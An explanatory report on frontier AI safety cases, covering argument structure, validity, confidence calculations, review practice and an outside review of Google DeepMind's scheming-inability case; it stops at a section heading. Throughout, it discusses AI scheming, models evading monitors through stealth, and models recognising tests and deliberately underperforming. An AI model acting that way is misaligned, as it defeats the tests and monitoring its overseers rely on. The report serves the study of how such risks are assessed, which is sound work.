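# Validity of frontier AI safety cases and what stakeholder agreement shows about them

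## What is a frontier AI safety case, and who is asked to accept it?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear reactors, aircraft and railways, usually before a decision to build, license or operate them. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to apply the practice to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. A frontier AI safety case is an argument that a particular model, used or released in a particular way, is unlikely to do serious harm. The reasoning is set out step by step so that people outside the team can look for weaknesses.

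Most of the safety documents that companies produce are not safety cases. The difference, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), is that a safety case must include an argument that the system poses no unacceptable risk. A checklist shows that the developer followed good practice, and a table of test results shows how the model scored, but neither explains why the practice or the scores are enough. Readers of a safety case assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

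### From reactor licensing to AI

Safety cases formally entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). At the time, assurance in energy, petrochemicals and transport mostly meant checking a design against product rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics concluded, according to Buhl and colleagues, that a firm could follow every rule without ever assessing the safety of its system as a whole. Safety cases required the firm to do that assessment and persuade a reviewer with its own argument.

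Safety cases are used across industries, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, and that such evidence is hard to produce given the nature of the risks. Practitioners mostly think they are effective. Some critics think they give false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review well.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, brought the idea to advanced AI by sorting the arguments that a developer might offer:

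- the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe;
- control measures would stop it even if it tried;
- it could cause a catastrophe but we can trust it not to;
- for systems much more powerful than today's, credible AI advisers vouch for it.

Buhl and colleagues expected developers to begin with inability arguments, which need only show that a model fails at certain dangerous tasks, and to need the other types of argument as capabilities grew. That shift seems to have begun. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI explained that it cannot yet rely fully on a model's alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend) during research. It therefore relies on sandboxes (sealed computing environments) and monitoring, and a safety argument based on such measures is a control argument in Clymer's terms.

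### The parts of a case, and two ways to draw them

Every safety case has a top-level claim, the conclusion that the whole case is meant to support. The author breaks this claim into sub-claims, and breaks those down further until they rest on evidence, such as test results, expert reports, and records of how people built the system. Each claim should also have a warrant (some engineers call it a side-claim), the stated reason why the sub-claims or evidence directly below are enough to support it. The table below shows an invented case for a fictional Model M, shortened to four lines, with the name of each part in the two common notations.

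| Part | Model M | Claims-Arguments-Evidence | Goal Structuring Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Model M is safe enough to offer to paying customers, through the company's own servers, for twelve months. | Claim | Goal |
| Sub-claim | Model M cannot break into a defended company network without expert help. | Claim | Goal |
| Warrant | A model that fails all forty practice break-ins would fail at real ones too. | Side-claim | Justification |
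| Evidence | In forty practice break-ins on simulated networks, Model M completed none. | Evidence | Solution |

A reviewer's main tool is the defeater, a specific doubt that, if true, would break a step of the argument or refute a claim. Suppose Model M recognised the practice networks as tests and held back. The evidence, forty failures out of forty, would still be accurate, but the warrant would be false, so the evidence would no longer support the sub-claim. The developer can answer a defeater with new evidence or by narrowing the claim. It can also leave the doubt unresolved, assess the risk and accept it, and the doubt then becomes a residual doubt.

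The example is also missing a warrant. The table gives one for the step from the evidence to the sub-claim, but not for the step from the sub-claim to the top claim. It would have to be something like "breaking into networks is the only way in which Model M could do serious harm", and hardly anyone would accept that once it was written down. Much of the value of writing out the argument is that it makes such assumptions explicit.

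The London safety consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence, which places an argument node between a claim and its support. The warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, belongs in that node. Researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation in the early 1990s, partly because they found it awkward to express safety arguments in Toulmin's scheme. Goal Structuring Notation has extra symbols for context, assumptions and the strategy that links a goal to its sub-goals, and a group of industrial and academic users published a standard for it in 2011. The two notations can express much the same arguments. One practical difference is that Goal Structuring Notation lets an author connect a goal directly to its sub-goals, so the warrant may go unstated.

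The top-level claim of a safety case means little until someone defines its terms. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case for a trillion-parameter model that anyone with a free online account can use. They define unacceptable risk as a chance of at least one in ten million per year that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The sketch allows for one year of expected improvement from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some additional training. Once the system exceeds that allowance, the case expires and the developer must prepare a new one. They do not claim that their sketch would be good enough for a real system.

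### Who decides what

Usually, the developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and it then goes to whoever makes the decision. These parties are not all answering the same question.

The developer has to decide whether it is willing to assert the top-level claim, and then whether to act on it. The most detailed public account of how a company might do this is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards success. 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) describes the process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Once the case is written, another member of the team looks for gaps and estimates the risk independently in a written dissent, and the people running the training must reply. The case then goes to senior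 leaders, including the research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

A board of directors mostly has to decide whether to back management's judgement, and it sees the evidence after executives have framed it. "Approved internally" can also mean quite different things at different companies, because the bodies involved differ. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review a decision, and a Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, reports that Anthropic escalated high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Google DeepMind had corporate governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, approve its response plans.

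Regulators ask whether a company has met its legal duties, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* maps the company's risk process onto California's frontier AI transparency law and the EU AI Act. Some public bodies do not want the deciding role. The AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the British government, states in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is contributing expertise and is not seeking to mandate requirements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants governments to do more. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026) reports that on 30 November he proposed compulsory risk assessments before training or internal use, testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations, and regulators with the power to block a model.

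An auditor checks the case against the underlying records: did the tests happen as described, and are the safeguards really in place? OpenAI's September guidelines give auditors enough access to verify the contents of a case. Outside evaluators usually take on a smaller technical question and run their own tests. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the division of labour: METR, for instance, looks at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, while Transluce looks for what OpenAI's own alignment tests miss. Apollo has four claims to assess, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quotes:

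- training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers;
- strong tests do not bring subversion out;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These read much like sub-claims in a safety case. Even if Apollo endorsed all four, it would not have endorsed the top-level claim, because someone else would have to show why the four are enough.

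Nobody asks the people who would bear the harm to decide anything. Usually, only a regulator represents them, if there is one. In the autumn of 2026, some American states went to court instead. Florida's attorney general asked for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails, as thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). California sued OpenAI over a series of incidents that the state's attorney general called a loss of control. Such lawsuits come after the company has made its decision, and often after the harm.

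### How far practice has got

In 2024 frontier developers had safety frameworks rather than safety cases. A framework is a company's standing policy for all its models that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one triggers. Sixteen companies had promised to publish one before an international summit in early 2025, and Buhl and colleagues counted four that had done so. To turn a framework into a safety case, a developer would have to argue that following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. Developers largely left that argument implicit in their frameworks.

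Anthropic moved closer to safety cases with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2025 version provided for an "affirmative case" that identifies the main risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, relies on published Risk Reports. It also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development whenever safeguards are inadequate. The company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A risk report can contain much of what a safety case does, but it may estimate the risk without addressing whether that risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind has published a safety case on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

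In September, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It said it was cautious because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not internal or external deployment. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced. Both posts describe a procedure, and neither presents a safety case for a named model, so outside readers can judge the procedure but not the argument that a particular model is safe. Thezvi thought that full adoption would put the company far ahead of current practice, but that everything on the list together would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny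 grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (2026) notes that much of the testing behind any such document still takes place inside the companies.

### Can companies make the case for very capable systems?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in 2025 that companies probably cannot produce high-assurance safety cases for AI systems that outperform top human experts and could replace nearly everyone who does cognitive work, at least if such systems arrive soon. A high-assurance safety case is an auditable argument that existential risk from a company's AI is very low. Greenblatt's working figure is a total risk below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If a company builds such a system within four years, he gives it less than a 20% chance of producing such a case.

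Security is part of the difficulty, because the case would very likely have to show that the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are safe from the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers. Greenblatt expects that no company will manage this in time without a crippling loss of productivity.

The rest is mostly about scheming. Even if all the evidence looked favourable, which he thinks unlikely, Greenblatt would put the chance of scheming at around 3%. Reaching 0.25% would take a further argument that cuts the odds about thirteenfold (a little over twelvefold by exact arithmetic). Control measures might provide that reduction, but he sees perhaps a 40% chance that they cannot deliver even a tenfold cut at a bearable cost. Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety research, adding the equivalent of six years of work by his optimistic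 estimate, but five of those years would come from systems so capable that they might need high-assurance cases themselves.

These numbers are one researcher's guesses, and somebody with a lower starting estimate for scheming would reach a milder conclusion. Greenblatt finds a case for 5% risk more viable. Defenders of safety cases largely do not dispute the technical premise. Buhl and colleagues had already accepted that nobody knows how to give reliable assurance for systems with much more dangerous capabilities. They propose starting with present systems, training reviewers, and funding research into the missing techniques. They also expect that writing out the argument will help the developer and outsiders spot flaws in a risk assessment, even if the safety case fails. If a system counts as unsafe until someone shows otherwise, a failed safety case is a reason not to proceed.

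The disagreement is about whether anyone would act on that reason. Greenblatt thinks nobody would, because the pause would have to last many years and a company that paused alone would no longer be competitive. He also doubts that a comparatively responsible company should pause alone. He worries about people building tests whose bad results would change nobody's behaviour.

Events since then count partly against Greenblatt's prediction. He observed that few companies had publicly considered slowing down for safety. In 2026 OpenAI paused training and held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. But Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, and Greenblatt was writing about years. Mathur reports that Amodei does not think voluntary commitments are enough either, because one company could endanger the public even if most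 of the others kept to safety standards. Greenblatt assumed that no government would compel the companies to act, so whether his prediction holds may depend more on legislation than on anything the companies write.

### Valid, accepted, acceptable

People easily confuse three questions about a safety case: whether its argument is valid, whether anyone has accepted it, and whether the risk is acceptable. Suppose that three executives and a board committee sign off on Model M. Their signatures show that they accepted the case, but not that failure in forty practice break-ins is a good guide to failure in real ones. That depends on the argument and its evidence, whichever way the board voted.

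Even if the argument is good and the yearly chance of a disaster with 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million, somebody had to choose that threshold. Greenblatt chose 0.25% for a different kind of harm and said he had some sympathy with 1%. Testing the model can't show which threshold is right, because that depends on the benefits, who receives them and who would be hurt. Testing also can't show which harms to count. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, and the company deals with smaller harms by other means. A safety case that uses this definition could be correct without covering an accident that kills two hundred people.

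## What makes a safety case valid?

One definition from safety engineering, which Feakins and colleagues quote, calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe. "Valid" can mean at least four things here, and a safety case can meet one requirement and fail the next:

- **logical validity:** if all the premises are true, the conclusion must be true;
- **soundness:** the argument is logically valid and its premises are in fact true;
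- **construct validity:** the tests measure the property that the developer says they measure;
- **fit to the decision:** the conclusion is about the system, setting and period that somebody actually has to decide on.

The argument that Model M is safe enough to sell because it fails at break-ins is not logically valid until the developer adds two premises: that unaided break-ins are the only way Model M could do serious harm, and that a model unable to do serious harm is safe enough to sell. With those premises, the argument is logically valid but unsound, because the first premise is false. Model M could also do serious harm through nerve agents or when used by customers who are themselves experts.

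Suppose the developer claims only that Model M's break-in score is zero, which it can prove. It ran the forty tests, the model completed none, and the scoring was correct, so the argument is sound. But if Model M deliberately underperformed, the score doesn't measure its ability to break in, and the case lacks construct validity. This becomes a problem of soundness once the developer adds the warrant that a zero score means the model can't break in. Construct validity still deserves a separate check, because an auditor who compared the case with the records would find nothing wrong.

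Suppose the tests were good and Model M can't break in. The safety case covers twelve months of customer access through the company's servers. In the fifth month, the company wants to let the model work inside the company network with access to internal code. The original argument still supports customer access as well as it did before, but it doesn't address whether to allow this internal use.

### An inability argument in symbols

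Some developers argue that a model cannot do severe harm by scheming because it lacks an ability that scheming would require. Let H stand for "the model can cause severe harm by scheming", S for "the model has stealth" (it can get past the people and software watching it), and A for "the model has situational awareness" (it knows enough about what it is and where it is running to exploit its position). The argument is then:

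1. H → (S ∧ A): severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness.
2. ¬S ∨ ¬A: the model lacks one or the other.
3. Therefore ¬H: the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming has roughly this form, which is valid. Line 2 is equivalent to ¬(S ∧ A), so the model does not have both abilities. Under line 1, severe harm requires both, so severe harm is impossible. The argument would still be valid if S and A stood for any other two conditions. Whether it establishes its conclusion therefore depends on whether the two premises are true and on what their terms mean.

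Line 1 is plausible only for harm by scheming. A model needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to give a customer dangerous instructions or to wreck a database by mistake, so the developer needs separate arguments for those harms. The amount of stealth a scheming model would need depends on how closely people monitor it. The developer also needs to define "the model", because several hundred copies that share notes may be able to do things that one copy cannot.

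Line 2 usually rests on tests, and the meaning of "stealth" can shift unnoticed between the two lines. In line 1, it means enough stealth to defeat the company's actual monitoring, but the tests show only that the model failed a particular set of stealth tasks. If S′ is the ability to pass those tasks, the developer has evidence for ¬S′, which alone implies nothing about S. To get from ¬S′ to ¬S, the argument needs the warrant S → S′, which says that any model stealthy enough to defeat the real monitoring would also pass the tests. This warrant is a claim of construct validity, and a model that could defeat the monitoring but deliberately failed the tests would refute it.

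### Should every step be deductive?

In a deductive step, the sub-claims guarantee the claim above them, while in an inductive step they only make it likely, as forty failures make a forty-first likely. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) acknowledged in *Assurance 2.0* that the steps in current practice are often inductive, and proposed making them "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary".

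One of their examples is the claim that a software testing process is sound. It has three sub-claims: the test procedure is sound, the engineers tested the actual software, and the oracle (whatever decides if the software passed) is sound. These suggest that the process is sound without guaranteeing it, because something else could have gone wrong. The step becomes deductive when the author adds a warrant that these three are the only threats to the process. The author then owes the reader evidence for that warrant too. With W for the warrant, C₁ to Cₙ for the sub-claims and C for the claim above them, the step reads:

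(W ∧ C₁ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ) → C

If an author can't yet justify a step in an unfinished case, they can insert the warrant "something missing here", with no evidence under it, to keep the gap visible.

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that sub-claims must logically entail the claim above them. If they only strongly suggest it, either the reasoning is fallacious or a sub-claim is missing, and the gap may hide a safety flaw. Their standard is "indefeasibility" rather than certainty. People must have searched for doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that would change the decision. Residual doubts that wouldn't change it may stay in the case.

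Test results can't logically guarantee a claim about future behaviour, so the deductive part of a safety case has to start one level above the evidence. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, proposed that reviewers accept a piece of evidence as a premise once it crosses some threshold of credibility. The rest of the argument is then ordinary logic.

To weigh the evidence itself, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how well it separates a claim from its denial. One measure comes from the codebreaking work of Good and Turing in the Second World War. With E for the evidence, it is:

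log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)]

Suppose Model M would certainly fail all forty break-ins if it lacked the ability, and would have a 1% chance of failing them all if it had the ability and tried. The ratio of these probabilities is 100, and its base-ten logarithm is 2. A reviewer who began with even odds would end up 99% confident that the model lacks the ability. If a capable Model M would also have an even chance of spotting the tests and holding back, the same forty failures would give a ratio of about 2 and a logarithm of about 0.3. The reviewer would then be about two-thirds confident.

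Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that AI weakens the basis for deductive safety arguments. Engineers in traditional fields start from a precise specification and work through the known ways parts fail. AI developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and find out afterwards what it can do. Often there is no settled right answer to test against, so developers argue that the model is no worse than some baseline. A company that builds on someone else's model may not control when that model changes. Lee and colleagues argue that the reasoning therefore shifts towards induction and statistics, and that safety cases need those methods alongside deduction.

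Toulmin also did not require a warrant to guarantee its conclusion. *Arguing on the Toulmin Model* (Hitchcock and Verheij, 2006) explains that under a warrant, facts of a certain kind entitle us to draw a certain kind of conclusion. We can be entitled to a conclusion that later turns out to be wrong.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because anyone can make an inductive step deductive by adding the warrant "if these sub-claims are true, so is the claim above". This moves the doubt from the step to the warrant without reducing it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to frontier AI and still describes a safety case as a mixture, in which the deductive steps must be valid and the inductive steps must cross a threshold set in advance.

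The deductive form is useful because it gives a reviewer something specific to challenge, but a tidy tree can make an argument look stronger than it is. Bloomfield and Rushby's software can check logical validity automatically, mainly by confirming that all parts of the tree connect to a single top claim and that every branch ends in evidence or a stated assumption. A developer could pass that check with warrants that nobody believes. Bloomfield and Rushby leave it to people to judge whether the argument is sound.

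### Common fallacies

Barrett and colleagues offer developers a checklist of doubts to raise about a cyber-misuse case. It includes three errors of reasoning:

- *Invalidity.* A step does not follow from its premises, often because the author never stated that a list of cases is complete.
- *Circularity.* The author relies on the conclusion to support itself. In their example, the developer cites an evaluation to show that a model lacks an ability, but the people who built the evaluation had assumed that AI systems lack it.
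- *Equivocation.* A key term changes meaning. "Uplift", the extra help that a model gives an attacker, may have a stricter meaning at the top of the tree than lower down. The slide from S to S′ above is an equivocation on "stealth".

Authors can also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the Second World War, when the American air force asked for advice on where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. But planes hit badly in the engine had not come back, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where there were no holes. Similarly, a developer that studies only the misuse attempts its monitors caught leaves out the ones they missed.

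Reviewers can also commit a fallacy, called denying the antecedent, by concluding that a top-level claim is false because they have refuted a sub-claim. For example, a bridge can be sound even if the engineer's calculations were wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore mark the higher claim as "unsupported" instead of "false". Lack of support is usually enough to stop a deployment, since the burden of proof is on the developer.

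### Putting a number on confidence

Thirty premises can each be reasonable while the conclusion is not, because small doubts add up. Even a perfectly deductive case has this problem. Researchers have tried to calculate how much confidence is left at the top, and the simplest method multiplies the confidence in the warrant by the confidence in each sub-claim:

P(C) = P(W) × P(C₁) × … × P(Cₙ)

Suppose a claim rests on nine sub-claims and a warrant, and a reviewer is 95% confident of each. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. The argument then gives only modest support for its conclusion, even though reviewers might accept each premise with little discussion.

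Premises are independent if learning that one is false would not change anyone's confidence in the others. Premises in a safety case are seldom independent. If all ten depend on one set of tests, they may all be true or all be false, and the overall confidence could then be as high as 0.95. At the other extreme, no two of them could be false at once, so the doubts would add up to ten times 5%, leaving a confidence of 0.50. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation "sum of doubts", and it gives a lower bound however the premises are related. The same ten judgements are therefore compatible with any overall confidence from 0.50 to 0.95.

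A reviewer can also multiply confidences when the premises are not independent, if each confidence is stated assuming the earlier premises are true. Bloomfield and Rushby argued that people who assess a sound case already do this implicitly, though they acknowledged that some readers would find that assumption too aggressive.

Both methods also give the top claim a higher number if the developer deletes a sub-claim along with its evidence, so a developer who lists twenty hazards will tend to score lower than one who lists five. Bloomfield and Rushby pointed out the problem with deletion, and replied that the remaining argument would no longer be deductive unless the deleted part had been redundant. They also warned that the absolute values mean little and are useful mainly for comparing arguments. In August 2025 they added a note withdrawing their recommendation of both methods for general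 use, because they had developed more precise ones that consider why the sub-claims support the claim above them.

Graydon and Holloway had already cast doubt on this kind of calculation by examining twelve proposals, as Bloomfield and Rushby recount. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how some probabilities depend on others. Five used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related approach, which can keep disbelief separate from lack of evidence, and two used other methods. Graydon and Holloway altered the inventors' own examples and found that every method could give implausible results. They also objected, according to Barrett and colleagues, that the inventors mostly illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them in experiments or against past projects. They wanted further validation before anyone used such numbers to help decide whether to put a critical system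 into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods fail because they assess soundness and confidence at the same time. They instead check the logic first and calculate confidence only for cases that pass. That order seems sensible, but they had not yet tested their approach on Graydon and Holloway's examples.

Most of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Barrett and colleagues, 2024) were also sceptical of quantitative methods. Thirteen had a negative view, one had a positive view, and five had no opinion or an unclear one. The paper also describes a much simpler measure, the Baconian probability, which just counts defeaters. A case with ten known defeaters, eight of them resolved, scores 8|10. The score doesn't show how much confidence should rise with each resolved defeater, and fatal and trivial doubts count equally.

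Barrett and colleagues tried both Assurance 2.0 methods on a fragment of a cyber-misuse case. The claim was that the developer could detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims divided the time into one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the model down. One warrant was that these activities would follow one another without delay. Each sub-claim had its own evidence and a warrant for that evidence, which made seven components in all.

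With illustrative inputs, including 60% confidence that monitoring would detect every new attack within a day, multiplying the confidence in each component gave an overall confidence of 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method gave a negative number, which the researchers rounded up to zero. By either method, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components to be 95% confident in the fragment. The researchers thought this would be very hard to achieve, especially for predictions such as whether executives would switch off a model at a cost to the company. A panel of language models acting as experts rated seven of eight known defeaters 62% to 73% likely to hold.

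The 99.3% figure would be the same for any argument with seven equally uncertain parts that all have to hold, so the experiment is better evidence about this argument structure than about cyber risk. Other structures could do better. If a developer had two independent arguments for the same claim, each with an 80% chance of being right, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was right. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether practical methods can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks would require, but they found that trying to produce the numbers can improve a case, partly by showing developers which doubts to investigate first.

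Confidence in a case is also different from the risk figure it states. Suppose a developer claims that the yearly chance of disaster is below one in ten million, and a reviewer is 95% confident in the argument. If the yearly risk is one in ten thousand when the argument is wrong, the 5% chance of error alone brings the overall risk to about five in a million, roughly fifty times the stated limit.

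### Do AI safety cases leave out most of the engineering?

Feakins and colleagues see a more basic flaw in the safety cases AI safety researchers have sketched so far, which they call alignment safety cases. Their main complaint is that these cases start too late. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and testing was only one of many steps. In an alignment safety case, the developer typically tests a finished model, fails to find a serious problem, and argues that the model is safe to deploy. Clymer and colleagues explicitly focused on deployment decisions, though they noted that their framework could be adapted to training. Safety engineers expect a case to begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. For a frontier model, the case might cover what the developer removed from the training data and whether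 managers considered the risks of a new architecture before anyone built it.

They also find the hazard analysis inconsistent. Alignment researchers often start from catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Feakins and colleagues ask when a badly specified goal becomes a hazard on that approach. Is it one from the beginning, or only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, and who decides? They criticise one published cyber case because the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument between the two. (Barrett and colleagues had by then drafted an argument for that claim, and the seven-day fragment comes from it.)

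Feakins and colleagues argue that developers who borrow the name "safety case" without the methods can no longer cite the use of safety cases in other industries as a reason for adopting them. They worry about "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that only confirms what the developer already believed.

A defender of alignment safety cases could reply that a model is not much like an engine. If developers discover a model's abilities only after training, as Lee and colleagues say, then early design decisions reveal far less about the finished model than they would about an engine, and the safety case has to rely more on tests of behaviour. Feakins and colleagues concede some of this. They expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to work poorly for frontier AI, and they accept that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which engineers in other industries derive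 their safety requirements.

A narrow scope can also be an advantage, because a board deciding on deployment needs an argument about deployment. A broader method doesn't remove the hard premises. In Feakins and colleagues' illustration, the top-level goal is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support it by examining two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They offer this only as a basic example, but a real case built that way would need a warrant that no other event matters, and other approaches have trouble with the same kind of completeness claim.

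The reply is weaker on evidence from development, which would help most where tests are least reliable. By Bloomfield and Rushby's reasoning, new evidence adds most when it would be surprising given the old evidence alone, but unsurprising if the claim is true. If Model M may have recognised its tests, a forty-first failure on a similar test would be unsurprising either way and add almost nothing. Records showing whether its training ever rewarded concealment would be a different kind of evidence. Developers hold these records, so a case that omits them is weaker than it needs to be. OpenAI's September guidelines, which apply to training, at least move in the direction that Feakins and colleagues want.

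### The Validity Case

Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, discuss construct validity for AI systems that make claims about people, for example in hiring or medicine. An institution that relies on such a claim would have to prepare a Validity Case, a reasoned account of why the evidence supports it. They don't discuss frontier safety cases, but "this applicant lacks diligence" and "this model lacks stealth" are both claims about a hidden property inferred from a score.

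In their main example, an employer uses a model that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. Managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence and want to reject low scorers automatically. Mukundan and colleagues distinguish three claims: a forecast, a judgement of character, and a claim that automatic rejection improves hiring. The model's accuracy supports only the forecast. Even the forecast may not hold for other applicants, because the employer has data only on the people it hired.

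They explain with a little probability why more data may not help. Let o be everything that anyone has observed and z the hidden property. A full account of both has the form:

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

The data can determine p(o), the pattern of observations. But q, which links those observations to the hidden property, can vary freely without further assumptions or a different kind of evidence. Two accounts can therefore fit every observation and still disagree about the hidden property. For Model M, one account is that the model can't break into networks, and another is that it can but holds back whenever it detects a test. Its forty failures fit both accounts, and four hundred would too. The developer has to justify an assumption that rules out holding back, or look for another kind of evidence, perhaps from the model's training or internal workings.

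A Validity Case has to answer seven questions. Several are ones a safety case should answer anyway, such as what exactly the claim is, what could undermine it, and why the evidence applies to this setting. The others are about use: how much reliance the evidence justifies, who must answer a challenge, and what changes would require a new assessment. An assessor then reaches one of four findings, each with its own consequence. The table applies them to Model M.

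| Finding | Consequence | How it could arise for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning. | Reformulate or withdraw it. | Nobody has defined "serious harm". |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is insufficient. | Get better evidence, narrow the use or withhold reliance. | The developer cannot rule out that the model held back. |
| The evidence supports a limited use. | Allow only that use, with monitoring. | The evidence covers customers on the company's servers, but not work inside its own network. |
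| The evidence contradicts the claim, or an important assumption fails. | Suspend reliance and reconsider past decisions. | Logs show that the model recognised the practice networks. |

The scheme is a proposal, and Mukundan and colleagues say its effectiveness still needs testing. They also say that a completed template gives no assurance by itself, and that reviewers need expertise, independence and access to the evidence. The duty to reconsider past decisions could be the most demanding part for AI developers, because a company may use the same tests on successive models. If Model M fooled the practice networks, the company would also have to reopen its decisions on any earlier models it had cleared using those networks.

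## How does a reviewer test a safety case, and what did one outside review find?

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, and all of them had used some form of peer or independent review. (An assurance case is the same kind of argument as a safety case, but it can also be about other properties, such as security.) They meant different things by review. Five described going through the argument one step at a time and asking whether the sub-claims support the claim above them. They contrasted this with reviews that mostly check spelling and notation. In Holloway and Wasson's iTest method, which the paper also describes, the reviewer asks of each step whether the syntax is proper, whether the premises are acceptable, whether the reasoning is acceptable, and whether it is justified to accept the conclusion.

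Nine of the 19 interviewees used checklists, taken from technical standards, published literature or their own experience. A checklist helps a reviewer notice that the author forgot a topic, but a case can cover every topic and still be wrong about one of them. Twelve had used defeaters, which are specific doubts about a case's argument. One interviewee's company had written a safety case for each release of its product. When its engineers first looked for doubts systematically, they found about 25 problems they had missed, around a dozen of which were hard to fix. Interviewees also complained that nobody can say when to stop looking for doubts.

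One interviewee worried that the profession relies on peer review more than it should. The interviews can't show whether it does, because they record what people do and think, 16 of the 19 interviewees had worked as reviewers, and the interviewers recruited from their own professional networks. To judge how well review works, researchers would need to see complete safety cases, which companies usually keep confidential. Google DeepMind, however, published a safety case, and outsiders then published a review of it.

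### The DeepMind case and its reviewers

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, includes a safety case for the claim that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. The argument, whose form was given earlier in symbols, is that severe harm requires both stealth and situational awareness, and the model lacks at least one of them. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues tested that argument using the Assurance 2.0 method in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

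Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Their combined expertise covered safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had not worked on a safety case before. Robin Bloomfield, one of the authors, helped to invent Assurance 2.0, so the review is not a neutral trial of that method. DeepMind clarified what the top-level claim meant before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers worked mainly from what DeepMind had published.

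The reviewers began by trying to show that the system was not safe to deploy. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends this approach to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. People who write a safety case usually believe their system is safe, and a reviewer who starts from the same belief is likely to miss the same things.

But people who set out to find faults will find some in almost any safety case, even a good one. The number of objections is therefore weak evidence against DeepMind's case, and each has to be judged on its merits. The reviewers also called DeepMind's evaluations thoughtful, commended the decision to release them openly, and found the argument unusually explicit for a public justification of deploying a frontier model.

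### What was DeepMind claiming?

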